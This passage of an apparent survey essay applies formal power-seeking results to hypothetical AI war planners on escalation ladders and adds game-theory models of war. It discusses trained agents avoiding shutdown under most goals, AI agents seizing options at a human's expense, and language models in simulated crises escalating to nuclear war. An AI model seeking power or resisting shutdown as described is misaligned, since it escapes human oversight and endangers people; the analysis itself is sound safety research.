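The move that leads to more POWER is not always the best move for most goals. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, yet north is the best move for just a third of random goals. The following layout gives the same figures. Going northeast leads to a corridor, which connects to two rooms where the agent can stay. Going north leads to a platform, where the agent can either stay or walk on to the corridor. The agent can reach three lasting outcomes from the platform and two from the corridor. But two-thirds of goals favor one of the rooms, and an agent with such a goal saves a step by going straight to the corridor, even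 though it has less POWER there.

A planner that maximizes POWER always goes north, while a goal-directed planner does so only if its goal requires it. Most goals don't, even though north offers more options.

### Imperfect and trained agents

The original theorems assume a perfect optimizer, which no real system is. Turner and Tadepalli replaced this assumption with retargetability, which means that changing an agent's goal or some other setting can redirect its choice. If every setting that leads an agent to a small set of outcomes A has n rearranged versions that lead it to a larger set B, with no overlap among the rearranged settings, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Several decision methods meet this condition, including some that learn by trial and error, but a program that runs into the ghost regardless of its settings does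 not.

Turner and Tadepalli tested the idea on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI agents because it gives few rewards. An agent that picks which screen to see after 1,000 steps will tend to leave the first room, because far more screens lie outside it. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the room, so changing its reward could not send it anywhere else. They speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, in which case the tendency toward power would grow with ability.

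As a complication, they also found that whether most goals favor a move can depend on what the goals are about, even when the player and the game stay the same. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it goes down. If goals concern only the first move, at least four times as many favor some other move as favor going down. If goals concern what happens later, most of them favor going down.

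Real agents get their goals from training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether such agents still tend to seek power. Many possible goals are consistent with the same training. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end, so its training had evidently not determined whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level.

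Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Its training doesn't determine the value of states it never visited, so swapping their rewards doesn't contradict anything it learned. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, it would avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

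The result assumes that the agent has learned a goal and has a long horizon, that every goal that fits its training is equally likely, and that the new situation never leads back to anything the agent saw in training. The last assumption comes closest to being true of an AI war planner at the top of the escalation ladder. Nobody has fought a war between nuclear powers at those levels, so a planner could have learned about them only from simulations and writing.

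Turner now thinks he was wrong to assume in his first paper that a trained agent pursues reward, since reward shapes a network during training and need not become the network's goal. He has added disclaimers to the paper and considers its focus on optimal agents misleading. He still likes the mathematics, but thinks the paper on retargetability is more likely to apply to real systems.

An imperfect agent may also have less power than its options suggest. Turner and colleagues observe that you could, in principle, pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. In one of their examples, the first branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of them each require finding a single action among an astronomical number. With random rewards, the second branch has more POWER for a perfect agent, 3/4 against 2/3.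 An agent that will never find the hidden actions gets only 1/2 from the second branch, so it does better on the first. Similarly, a military option that works on paper but that no staff could carry out in time adds almost no power.

### Whose goals are being counted?

An agent acts only on its actual goal, so counting rearrangements of that goal may tell us very little about what it will do. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options means that most rearrangements of the values favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same would be true of an intelligent agent with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

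This is surely right about an agent whose goal we know. For the program supplying the blockaded island, we should do the calculation with its actual objective. When we don't know the goal, counting goals gives at least a first guess, and Krakovna and Kramar improve it by leaving out goals that don't fit the training. But they still treat the remaining goals as equally likely, which is the step Thorstad rejects. How training selects among those goals is an empirical question that these theorems can't answer.

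In Thorstad's other main example, designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the agent can reach three lasting outcomes elsewhere, 97 percent of random goals will send it to Dreamland. Thorstad concludes that either the problem of agents resisting shutdown has an easy solution, or a clever agent would see that the 97 states are all much the same. In the second case, the number of states outside the off switch was never good evidence that the agent would resist shutdown.

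I find this objection the most useful one for thinking about escalation. Lawrence Freedman counted almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons on Kahn's ladder, and a planner with random goals over the rungs would tend to choose them because there are so many. A planner that mostly cares whether its country survives would distinguish far fewer than thirty outcomes.

The same difficulty arises when every state includes a log of all the agent's past actions. No two paths then lead to the same state, so the world becomes a branching tree. If the agent always has the same number of actions available and rewards are independent, every state has the same POWER. This includes the off state, as long as the log keeps recording presses of buttons that no longer work.

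Turner agreed in an online exchange about the theorems that most goals in such a world wouldn't favor any particular kind of action unless one restricted the goals. Restricting them seems fair, because hardly anyone wants a particular sequence of button presses for its own sake, and a war planner's goals would presumably concern things like territory, ships and lives. But the theorems then start from an assumption about what goals are like.

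### More choices without more safety

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that a superintelligent AI called Sia has random desires and asks what she would tend to choose. In a single choice between any two acts, her desires are equally likely to favor either one. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to keep her desires as they are, and to choose acts that allow more choices later.

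The last bias is consistent with the results of Turner and colleagues. If Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow, today's prize will be her favorite one time in ten, so she will usually wait.

But having more choices does not necessarily make an agent safer. Gallow has Sia choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for at most ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans, one for each number of times she could intend to pull the trigger, from zero to ten. If random desires made each plan equally likely, she would play ten times out of eleven. Yet a plan to play all ten rounds leaves her alive only about 16 percent of the time.

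The example works because Sia might care whether she stops after the third round or the fourth. If she cares only about being alive or dead, half of all random desires favor life, and if she has one of these she takes the safe option at once. Escalation can offer a similar choice, in which a risky move leads to further decisions if all goes well. A planner's willingness to take that risk for the sake of the later decisions depends on whether its objective gives them value in themselves. An option-maximizing planner's objective may do so.

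Gallow's first bias is in the opposite direction. He scores how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, a coin toss about 0.71, and four equally likely results 0.5. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, acts with higher scores are more likely to be her favorite and also more likely to be her least favorite, because averaging over possible results pulls a gamble's value toward the middle. An escalation with an unpredictable outcome would score low.

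These biases may also be small. Gallow notes that people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

### Power over others

None of the theorems so far involves other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with long horizons would gather resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Thorstad points out that an agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but that its goals could be to save the whales. He also cites Gallow's observation that getting rid of people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

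The philosopher Christian Tarsney agrees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that one person's power need not reduce another's. In his example, friends ordering pizza are all so meek that each would go along with whatever another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Once people want different things and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly a contest, as Beaufre assumed from the start.

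Tarsney nevertheless defends a modest version of the claim that agents tend to seek power, in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He measures power by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get it. Gallow had objected that if gaining power requires no sacrifice, it is valuable only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that idealized results can still be informative, though he admits that real choices almost always close off some options.

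He also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His example has four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest does better with the first option, which avoids that outcome with certainty, than with the second, which avoids it with probability 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and cares for nothing else does better with the second option, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

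The POWER formula gives a complete ranking only because someone has already chosen the goals to average over. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the two options in this example both score exactly 0.6. Two war planners facing the same choice, one built above all to avoid a nuclear attack on its own country and the other to win, would rank the options differently by how much power each gave them.

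Tarsney thinks the theory predicts much more about agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximizer values absolute power at least as highly as anything else, and values nearly absolute power almost as much. He expects the theory to predict relatively little in a world of many strong actors, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying to is dangerous.

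For war planners, the theory's predictions should therefore be strongest where one side is overwhelmingly more powerful. Escalation dominance under the Air Force's strict definition is close to absolute power over a single conflict. Between nuclear rivals that can destroy each other's cities, neither side comes close to having such power.

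## Putting the ladder into the power model

Kahn's ladder translates fairly easily into the kind of model that Turner and colleagues used for their theorems.

| In strategy | In the power model |
|---|---|
| Rung | State |
| Capability to fight at a rung | Action that leads to that state |
| Moving the conflict to the rung | Taking the action |
| Annihilation | Terminal state |
| War aims | Rewards |
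| How far ahead leaders look | Discount rate |

The ladder doesn't match the model exactly in places. A state in a Markov decision process has to include everything that affects what can happen next, but a rung describes only how intense the conflict is. Two countries on the same rung may have very different arsenals. The adversary has no row in the table because the model has only one agent, so the adversary's behavior has to be included in the probabilities that an action leads to each state.

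The next three models are invented illustrations that apply Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER to ladders much simpler than Kahn's. As before, rewards are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is very close to 1, so a planner that can still reach k lasting outcomes has a POWER of k/(k + 1).

An option-maximizing planner in these models always makes the move that leads to the most POWER. A goal-directed planner starts with one set of random rewards as its goal and moves toward the outcome with the highest reward.

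### A ladder that runs both ways

A ladder might have five rungs: a diplomatic crisis, a show of force, a conventional war, a limited nuclear war and an all-out nuclear war. The planner can stay on any rung indefinitely or move up or down one rung at a time, so it can reach every rung from any other. Its POWER is 5/6, about 0.83, on all five, so an option-maximizing planner has no reason to climb or come down.

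The scores are equal only in the limit as the discount rate approaches 1. At a discount rate of 0.99, neighboring rungs can differ by at most 0.01 under the theorem about reversible moves, so the top and bottom can differ by at most 0.04. The middle rung scores highest, about 0.003 above either end, because a planner there is closer on average to whichever rung turns out to be best.

Kahn's elevator would remove even this difference. Turner and colleagues prove that a state has the highest possible POWER if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and then stay there. If people can ride directly to any floor, all the floors have the same POWER at any discount rate.

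A planner with a much shorter horizon has a stronger reason to climb. Suppose it counts the rungs it can reach in two moves, which is roughly how empowerment works. It can reach three from the bottom, for an empowerment of about 1.6 bits, and all five from the middle, for about 2.3 bits. It would climb from a diplomatic crisis into a conventional war because it has more options there, which is also why the simulated particle drifted to the middle of its box. If it looked four moves ahead, it could reach all five rungs from anywhere, so every rung would score the same and it would stay where it was. A war planner that looks only a few moves ahead could therefore climb just to have more rungs within reach.

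A goal-directed planner is equally likely to prefer any of the five rungs, so it has a four in five chance of leaving the bottom rung. This is not very serious on this ladder, because the planner can come back down if someone corrects its goal.

### A ladder that only goes up

Now suppose that the planner can stay on a rung or climb, but never come down.

| Rung | Outcomes still within reach | POWER | Lost by climbing one rung |
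|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic crisis | 5 | 5/6 (0.83) | 0.03 |
| Show of force | 4 | 4/5 (0.80) | 0.05 |
| Conventional war | 3 | 3/4 (0.75) | 0.08 |
| Limited nuclear war | 2 | 2/3 (0.67) | 0.17 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1/2 (0.50) | – |

An option-maximizing planner stays at the bottom of the escalation ladder. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. For most goals, the robot does best not to break the vase right away, because breaking it leaves the robot fewer options later.

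Each step up the ladder reduces a planner's options by more than the one before, so a planner that values having them is least reluctant to climb at the bottom. If its designers also rewarded it with 0.04 on the same scale for each rung it climbed, it would make a show of force and stop there. A reward of 0.1 would lead it to escalate to a limited nuclear war.

The goal-directed planner behaves as it did on the two-way ladder. It leaves the bottom four times in five and goes all the way to the top one time in five, but now it can't come back. Irreversibility restrains a planner that values its options, but not one that already has a goal, because it loses nothing by closing off the alternatives.

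The alarming one-in-five rate of all-out nuclear war comes from the assumption that a random goal is as likely to favor annihilation as any other outcome. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal were to be in the off state, the off state would have the most POWER. People who build war planners presumably don't want annihilation. If the top two rungs have no value under any goal, POWER on the five rungs, from bottom to top, becomes 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 0 and 0. The option-maximizing planner still stays at the bottom and the goal-directed planner leaves it two times in three, but neither ever starts a nuclear war.

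The number of rungs matters too. Thirty of Kahn's forty-four rungs lie at or above "barely nuclear war". On a one-way ladder with all forty-four, a planner with a random goal would end up on one of those thirty about 68 percent of the time. If the thirty counted as a single outcome under every goal, the figure would fall to about 7 percent.

An option-maximizing planner at the bottom of the ladder can't gain POWER by moving, but it can gain some by adding rungs. A sixth rung would raise its POWER from 0.83 to 0.86. Lo, Ng and Lo argue in a 2022 student essay, *Reconstructing the Ladder*, that states create and destroy rungs through new capabilities, public statements and patterns of behavior, and that geography does too. The Eisenhower administration chose not to match Soviet conventional forces and announced that it would answer attacks with nuclear weapons, which in effect removed conventional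 war from the American ladder. The Kennedy administration put it back by modernizing equipment and improving airlift. An option-maximizing planner would tend to do what Kennedy did, and build up forces without using them.

The planner would not normally need to mobilize those forces early, because POWER already counts outcomes it could reach only by mobilizing first. This does not hold when mobilization is slow. After terrorists attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, India moved its main forces toward the border with Pakistan, but Pakistan mobilized before India's forces were in position. India then developed a plan for small, fast strikes, called Cold Start, which Lo and colleagues treat as a new rung.

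### War as a gamble

On both ladders a war is just one more place to stay, so a planner can't gain any options by fighting. Real wars sometimes leave the winner with more choices than it had before. A simple way to include this is to treat war as a bet. The planner wins with probability p and can then choose among m lasting outcomes. If it loses, it has to live with a single outcome that someone else chooses. Its expected POWER is:

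p × m/(m + 1) + (1 − p) × 1/2

Averaging over victory and defeat follows Turner and colleagues, who compare actions by the average POWER of the states they may lead to. The odds of victory can differ between kinds of war, just as a country can dominate one region of Kahn's ladder and not another. If the planner holds back, it is certain to keep three outcomes.

| Choice | Chance of winning (p) | Outcomes open to the winner (m) | Expected POWER | Chance of winning needed to beat holding |
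|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | – | 3 | 0.75 | – |
| Conventional war | 0.5 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Limited nuclear war | 0.8 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | No chance is high enough |

An option-maximizing planner holds. All-out nuclear war scores worst even though the planner would probably win it, because the winner has no more choices afterward than the loser.

But the decision is close, and small changes reverse it. If the chance of winning the conventional war rises to 0.9, that war scores 0.86 and the planner starts it. If holding will get worse until only one outcome is left, holding scores 0.50 and limited nuclear war becomes the best choice. With both changes, the planner fights the conventional war.

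The planner's choice depends on whether it can go back, what would remain after victory, and whether its position will get worse if it waits, but not on the height of the rung.

For a planner with three outcomes still available, even a victory that opened up every possible outcome would not justify a war it expected to lose more often than not. A planner with only one outcome left would accept any chance of winning, however small, as long as victory left it at least two outcomes, because defeat would leave it no worse off. RAND makes a similar point about governments that an enemy wants to overthrow, whose leaders have little reason to hold back if they expect prison or execution when they lose. It also describes Germany's V-weapon attacks on Britain and Japan's kamikaze attacks as desperate gambles to stave off defeat.

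### Closing windows

Strategists call a temporary chance to attack or escalate a window of opportunity. According to RAND, such windows can last for hours, before an enemy mobilizes, or for decades, while a rival's economy grows. Weapons that an enemy could destroy in a first strike give their owner a reason to use them before they are lost. During the Cold War, this was one argument for putting missiles on submarines, whose owners could safely wait.

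Other countries can also create a window without meaning to. RAND cites the political scientist Barry Posen, who warned in the 1980s that NATO's conventional attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might make Soviet leaders fear that they would soon be unable to retaliate, and lead them to use nuclear weapons while they still could. RAND told the US Air Force that its preference for fast strikes on enemy command systems could have the same effect.

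In the gamble, even a small risk of this kind makes limited nuclear war worth more than waiting. Let q be the chance that the planner's window closes and the value of holding falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Waiting is then worth 0.75 − 0.25q, which is less than the 0.74 for limited nuclear war once q exceeds 4 percent.

The planner is this sensitive partly because the figure for holding assumes that it gives up fighting for good. If it could instead hold now and still start the conventional war later at the same odds, its POWER would be about 0.83, because it could wait to learn its goal and fight only if the goal called for it. Limited nuclear war would then become the better choice only if the window had more than about a 27 percent chance of closing completely. Having the conventional war available adds about 0.08 to the planner's POWER, but starting that war would cut its POWER to 0.70. An option-maximizing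 planner would therefore keep the ability to fight this war and not use it unless it expected to lose that ability.

Time pressure may affect language models in a similar way. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models generally climbed through intermediate rungs, but under a deadline two of them proved capable of jumping straight from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war.

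A goal-directed planner judges the same bets by its own rewards. If it had to choose between holding and the conventional war, it would choose war under about 39 percent of random goals. If the choice were between holding and the limited nuclear war, it would choose war under about 45 percent, even though that war scores slightly worse than holding on average.

Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure has bad consequences. These percentages are a toy version of that calculation. He expects the difficulty to be in justifying the assumptions about goals and risks, which are made up here.

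### What happens with other goals

The result for the one-way ladder does not depend on which goals go into the average. A planner at the bottom can climb and then do anything a planner higher up could do, so with a long horizon the lower rung always has at least as much POWER. Comparing positions by the lotteries they offer, as Tarsney does, puts the rungs in the same order.

The gamble is more fragile because holding and fighting lead to different outcomes, so neither choice includes the other. Tarsney's agent that dreads a single outcome is an extreme case of what he calls an easy-to-please agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. His agent that wants a single outcome is an extreme case of a hard-to-please agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible.

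Suppose every outcome is worth either 1 (fully acceptable) or 0 (useless). Each outcome has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable to an easy-to-please planner and a 10 percent chance of being acceptable to a hard-to-please one.

| Choice | Rewards spread evenly | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, with three outcomes | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.27 |
| Conventional war | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
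| Limited nuclear war | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hold, with one outcome | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An easy-to-please planner has almost nothing to gain from fighting. It will fail to find an acceptable outcome about once in a thousand times if it holds, and about once in fifty if it fights a limited nuclear war. The hard-to-please planner starts the conventional war at even odds, because three outcomes will probably not include anything it wants and nine might.

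The near tie in the first column therefore comes from evenly spread rewards. A planner ordered to avoid disaster resembles the easy-to-please one, and a planner ordered to accept only total victory resembles the hard-to-please one. The war aims people give a planner may matter more than how much it values its options.

Evenly spread rewards also give the loser 0.5 on average, which is oddly high for a defeat. If defeat is worth nothing to any goal, the conventional war scores 0.45, the limited nuclear war 0.64 and the all-out war 0.45. Holding, at 0.75, is then clearly the best choice. But if holding is about to fall to 0.50, the limited nuclear war is still better, so the effect of a closing window doesn't depend on the high value given to defeat.

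The least reliable number in the gamble is m. Nobody can say whether winning a conventional war leaves nine outcomes open. They might be versions of the same occupation with slightly different borders. If the planner distinguished only two of them, the war would score 0.65 even with a 90 percent chance of winning, and the planner would hold. Or someone might describe the peace in as much detail as the victory and find nine possible settlements. Holding would then score 0.90, and no war in the table would score higher.

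This is Thorstad's Dreamland argument applied to war. Designers could keep the planner peaceful by filling its model with harmless peaceful outcomes, unless it recognized that these were all much the same. Biasing the planner toward war by accident is probably easier. A military simulation may well describe battles in much more detail than negotiations, and an option-maximizing planner using it would then find more options in war than in peace.

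### Which ladder is more realistic

RAND thinks the ladder can seriously mislead people who take it literally. One reason is that unlike acts are hard to rank, such as trying to kill a nation's leader and gravely insulting its religion. This is a serious problem for Kahn's ladder but not for the power model, which uses only the connections between states. On the one-way ladder, a state is "higher" than another only in the sense that the planner can't return from it to the other.

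RAND's other objection, that "you cannot fall up a ladder", directly affects the choice between the two ladders. In an armed conflict, states usually find it easier to escalate than to de-escalate. RAND prefers the image of a treacherous slope, where going down a little may help the traveler along, and may even be necessary, but keeping control is difficult. It describes the European leaders of July 1914 as crossing that slope with very poor visibility.

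During a war, this slope is more like the one-way ladder, because broken limits are hard to restore. Accidents can escalate a war but almost never calm one down. As losses mount, each side also feels a greater need to win, so thresholds that once seemed forbidding become easier to cross.

In RAND's view these pressures are weaker before any fighting starts, though leaders still worry about their reputations. A more realistic ladder would therefore let the planner move freely between a diplomatic crisis and a show of force, but only upward once conventional war begins. POWER would be 0.83 on the two lowest rungs and 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50 on the three above them. An option-maximizing planner would be indifferent between a diplomatic crisis and a show of force, but it would not start a conventional war.

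Even moves onto the upper rungs can sometimes be reversed. A state can soften its war aims, though RAND finds that this seldom happens except under extreme duress. Thresholds can also change between wars. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare caused a sensation in the First World War but attracted little notice as an escalation in the Second. The threshold for using poison gas rose. Both sides had used it against each other in the First World War, but neither did so in the Second, although the major combatants had invested heavily in chemical weapons.

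RAND gives two general reasons why more wars don't escalate all the way. One is that escalation usually has drawbacks as well as gains, such as heavier casualties, hostile opinion abroad or worse relations with the enemy after the war. These drawbacks leave the winner with less, so the gamble can represent them with a smaller m. The other reason, as Kahn also thought, is fear of the adversary's reaction. A model with a single planner can't represent that fear, because it includes no one else who can escalate.

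## Adding an opponent who can also escalate

Escalation dominance depends on how the adversary can respond, but the war gambles above combined all possible responses into one number, the planner's chance of winning. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, instead models the adversary as a second decision-maker.

### A game with four rungs

Two states, A and B, are in a crisis over territory. Either can escalate the conflict one rung at a time, but neither can de-escalate it. The conflict settles on a rung when neither side wants to go further. Both know each side's payoff at every rung. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

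| Rung | At first (A, B) | After A improves its nuclear weapons (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Conventional war | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Limited nuclear war | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| All-out war | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction, starting with the last possible decision and working back to the first. In a limited nuclear war, neither side escalates, because each would lose 100 points in an all-out war. In a conventional war, A is happy with its 7 points, but B has only 2 and uses nuclear weapons to get 3. In the crisis, A can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear and leave it with 3, so it keeps its 6. B keeps its 4 for the same reason.

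A then builds better weapons for a limited nuclear war, which would now be worth 4 to A and 1 to B. In a conventional war, B would get 2 if it didn't escalate and 1 if it went nuclear, so it wouldn't escalate. A therefore starts a conventional war and gets 7.

A never uses the new weapons, yet having them moves the conflict up one rung, only because they change B's decision. If they had raised A's payoff to 4 but left B's at 3, B would still have gone nuclear and A would have stayed in the crisis. If they had cut B's payoff to 1 without changing A's, A would still have gone to war.

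A dominant state is supposed to have good reason to keep a conflict at a low level, but A does not. A would rather win a small war than continue the current crisis, but it would prefer a good enough deal to either.

### Why A and B might not make a deal

The payoffs add up to 10 in the crisis and 9 in the conventional war, so the war wastes a point. If the two sides can divide the territory as they like, B could offer A a settlement worth 7.5 and keep 2.5. Both would be half a point better off than in the war, and A would have gained 1.5 points from its superiority without fighting. Any split that gives A between 7 and 8 would also leave both better off than in the war.

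The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this is true of wars in general. If A would win with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. In his example, two people can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each person between $31 and $69. The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling.

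Fearon therefore asked what stops rational states from finding a deal that both prefer to war. One answer is private information. Suppose A has its new weapons but doesn't know how much B fears nuclear war. A limited nuclear war is worth 1 to B if B is timid and 3 if B is stubborn. A seizes some of the territory, and B must accept the loss or fight. Either kind of B will accept being left with 3 points, which gives A 7. If A leaves B only 2.5, a timid B will accept, but a stubborn B will fight, the war will turn nuclear, and A will get 4.

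If A is 90 percent sure that B is timid, taking 7.5 is worth 7.15 on average, slightly more than the safe 7. So A accepts a one in ten chance of nuclear war for an average gain of 0.15 points. A stubborn B would like to warn A, but a timid B would give the same warning, so A learns nothing from it. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, talking beforehand, with no penalty for lying, changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least if A doesn't choose its demand at random. Evidence would help more, but a state that reveals how it plans to win may make the plan useless.

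The other main obstacle to a peaceful deal is that either side can break its promises. Suppose A and B divide 10 points a year, and A will have new weapons ready next year. A limited nuclear war now would settle the dispute for good and leave each side with 3 points a year. If B waits, it gets 4 points this year and 2.5 every year after that. B does better by attacking now if its discount factor, the weight it gives next year's points relative to this year's, is above two-thirds. A could try to buy B off, but even if A handed over all 10 points this year, B would still attack at a discount factor above about 0.93. B needs a promise that A won't use its new strength later, and nobody can enforce one.

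Fearon points out that the declining state in such a case attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia was growing stronger, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. He also notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength. A gets 6 points a year without the weapons and 3 if B attacks to prevent them, so against a far-sighted B it does better not to build them, provided B can check that it hasn't.

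Fearon also considers the advantage of striking first. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75 percent of the time. Each side then expects $55 from a surprise attack, and no division of $100 gives both that much. He doubts that leaders have often faced such an extreme case, even in July 1914, and thinks smaller first-strike advantages make war more likely by leaving fewer workable deals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, extends his argument to a race for superhuman AI, in which a state might attack before its rival's program succeeds.

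### Zagare and Kilgour's escalation game

The four-rung game is a toy, but it resembles the one in Kilgour and Zagare's *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (2007). There, a Challenger can leave things alone or start a conflict. If it starts one, the Defender can give in, reply in kind or escalate. The Challenger can then escalate too, and if it does so after a reply in kind, the Defender gets a last chance to match the escalation. In the paper, a player's threat is credible if the other player believes the first would rather carry it out than give in.

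When both sides know each other's preferences, nobody fights in this game. Either the Challenger accepts the status quo or the Defender yields immediately. The Challenger always accepts the status quo if the Defender would rather fight than yield at both levels. A strong position at every level can therefore keep the peace when the state that holds it is satisfied with the status quo.

The four-rung game ends in a war that both sides foresee, and the war happens because A prefers a conventional war to the crisis. Kilgour and Zagare assume that their Challenger never has this preference. They acknowledge that limited wars can happen if they drop this assumption, but say such wars are easy to explain. Their example is Prussia's attack on Austria in 1866. Austrian resistance could not make Prussia regret the war, but France might have intervened to save Austria. That risk helps explain why Bismarck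 offered generous terms after his decisive victory.

In their game, limited conflict comes from uncertainty about how the other side will respond. In the numerical example, the Challenger gets 60 if it doesn't start a conflict, 100 if it starts one and the Defender gives in, and 40 from a limited conflict. If the Defender will either give in or reply in kind, starting a conflict is the better choice when the chance of its giving in is more than one in three. If the Defender replies in kind, the Challenger must decide whether to escalate. A Challenger willing to fight an all-out war gets 45 by escalating if the Defender then backs down and 25 if it doesn't, compared with 40 for stopping, so it stops if it puts the chance of another reply above one in four. After being surprised once, it probably thinks another reply is likely.

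Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern in the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when France gave up its claim to the upper Nile after Britain unexpectedly resisted, and in the Soviet retreats over Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962. They also apply it to Korea, where the United Nations command scaled back its aims after China entered the war. The model can't predict when a conflict will stay limited, because it has between two and six equilibria, or stable patterns of behavior, for any set of beliefs. The main lesson for a war planner is that a rational side can start a limited war by misjudging its opponent.

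### Buying weapons as power-seeking

A's purchase of weapons is the step in the four-rung game that most resembles power-seeking. An advantage in limited nuclear war could help a state that wants territory, wants to protect an ally, or fears an invasion, as instrumental convergence would predict.

The POWER formula gives the same answer if B's decisions are held fixed at the ones found by backward induction. Before the purchase, A can settle the conflict on three rungs: the crisis, limited nuclear war and all-out war. It can't settle on conventional war because B would use nuclear weapons. With random goals and a long horizon, that gives A a POWER of 3/4. After the purchase, A can settle on all four rungs, which raises its POWER to 4/5.

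An option-maximizing planner in A's place would therefore buy the weapons but stay in the crisis, because starting a conventional war would leave it only three rungs. A goal-directed planner with A's payoffs buys the same weapons and goes to war. B loses what A gains. Before the purchase, B could settle on any of the four rungs. Once A is going to attack, B can no longer stay in the crisis, and its POWER falls from 4/5 to 3/4.

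B can respond by buying weapons too. Suppose the weapons cost each side half a point and B's purchase returns the limited nuclear rung to 3 points each. Matching A leaves B with 3.5 points in the crisis, more than the 2.5 it would get from a settlement. A ends up with 5.5, less than it had at the start. A goal-directed A won't start the race if it expects B to match it, but it will if it thinks B is too slow or too poor to keep up. The half point doesn't matter to an option-maximizing A unless the money could have bought it other options. If B matches it, A's POWER returns to its starting value of 3/4, so A loses no POWER by trying.

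Strategists call the wider problem the security dilemma. When no higher authority can protect them, states that arm for their own safety make others less safe, whether they mean to or not. Fearon argues that the dilemma alone doesn't explain war, since frightened states could still make a deal. But it does explain why a planner that only wanted to keep its country's options open could start an arms race.

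An arms purchase can make the other side more cautious or more aggressive. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states that each decide whether to grab a larger share of a disputed territory. If war would be very damaging, a state that expects its opponent to be aggressive holds back. If war would do fairly little damage and moving first is a big advantage, the same expectation makes it more aggressive, and each state's fear increases the other's. Defenses that reduce the damage a state would suffer in war, such as President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield, make it more willing to grab territory and less willing to concede. When war would be very damaging, both effects restrain the opponent, so a state has reason to build more defenses than protection alone would justify.

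### One agent's options against another's

Turner and colleagues left open when one agent's POWER comes at another's expense. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, explored this in simulations with two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They first trained the human agent on many random goals in a world where the AI wasn't yet trying to do anything. Then they held the human's behavior fixed and trained the AI against it, assuming that AI will learn so much faster than people that human behavior will barely change in the meantime. An agent's POWER at a given pair of positions is the reward it can expect from there, averaged over many pairs of goals.

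The agents move around a maze with 31 open cells. Their goals are unrelated, and at first they can pass through each other. Even so, positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. For agents with a very short horizon (a discount rate of 0.1), the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.54, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means strictly opposed. In one comparison by Harris and Suo, the human's POWER drops from 0.680 to 0.653 when the AI stands at a junction instead of in a corridor, although the human hasn't moved.

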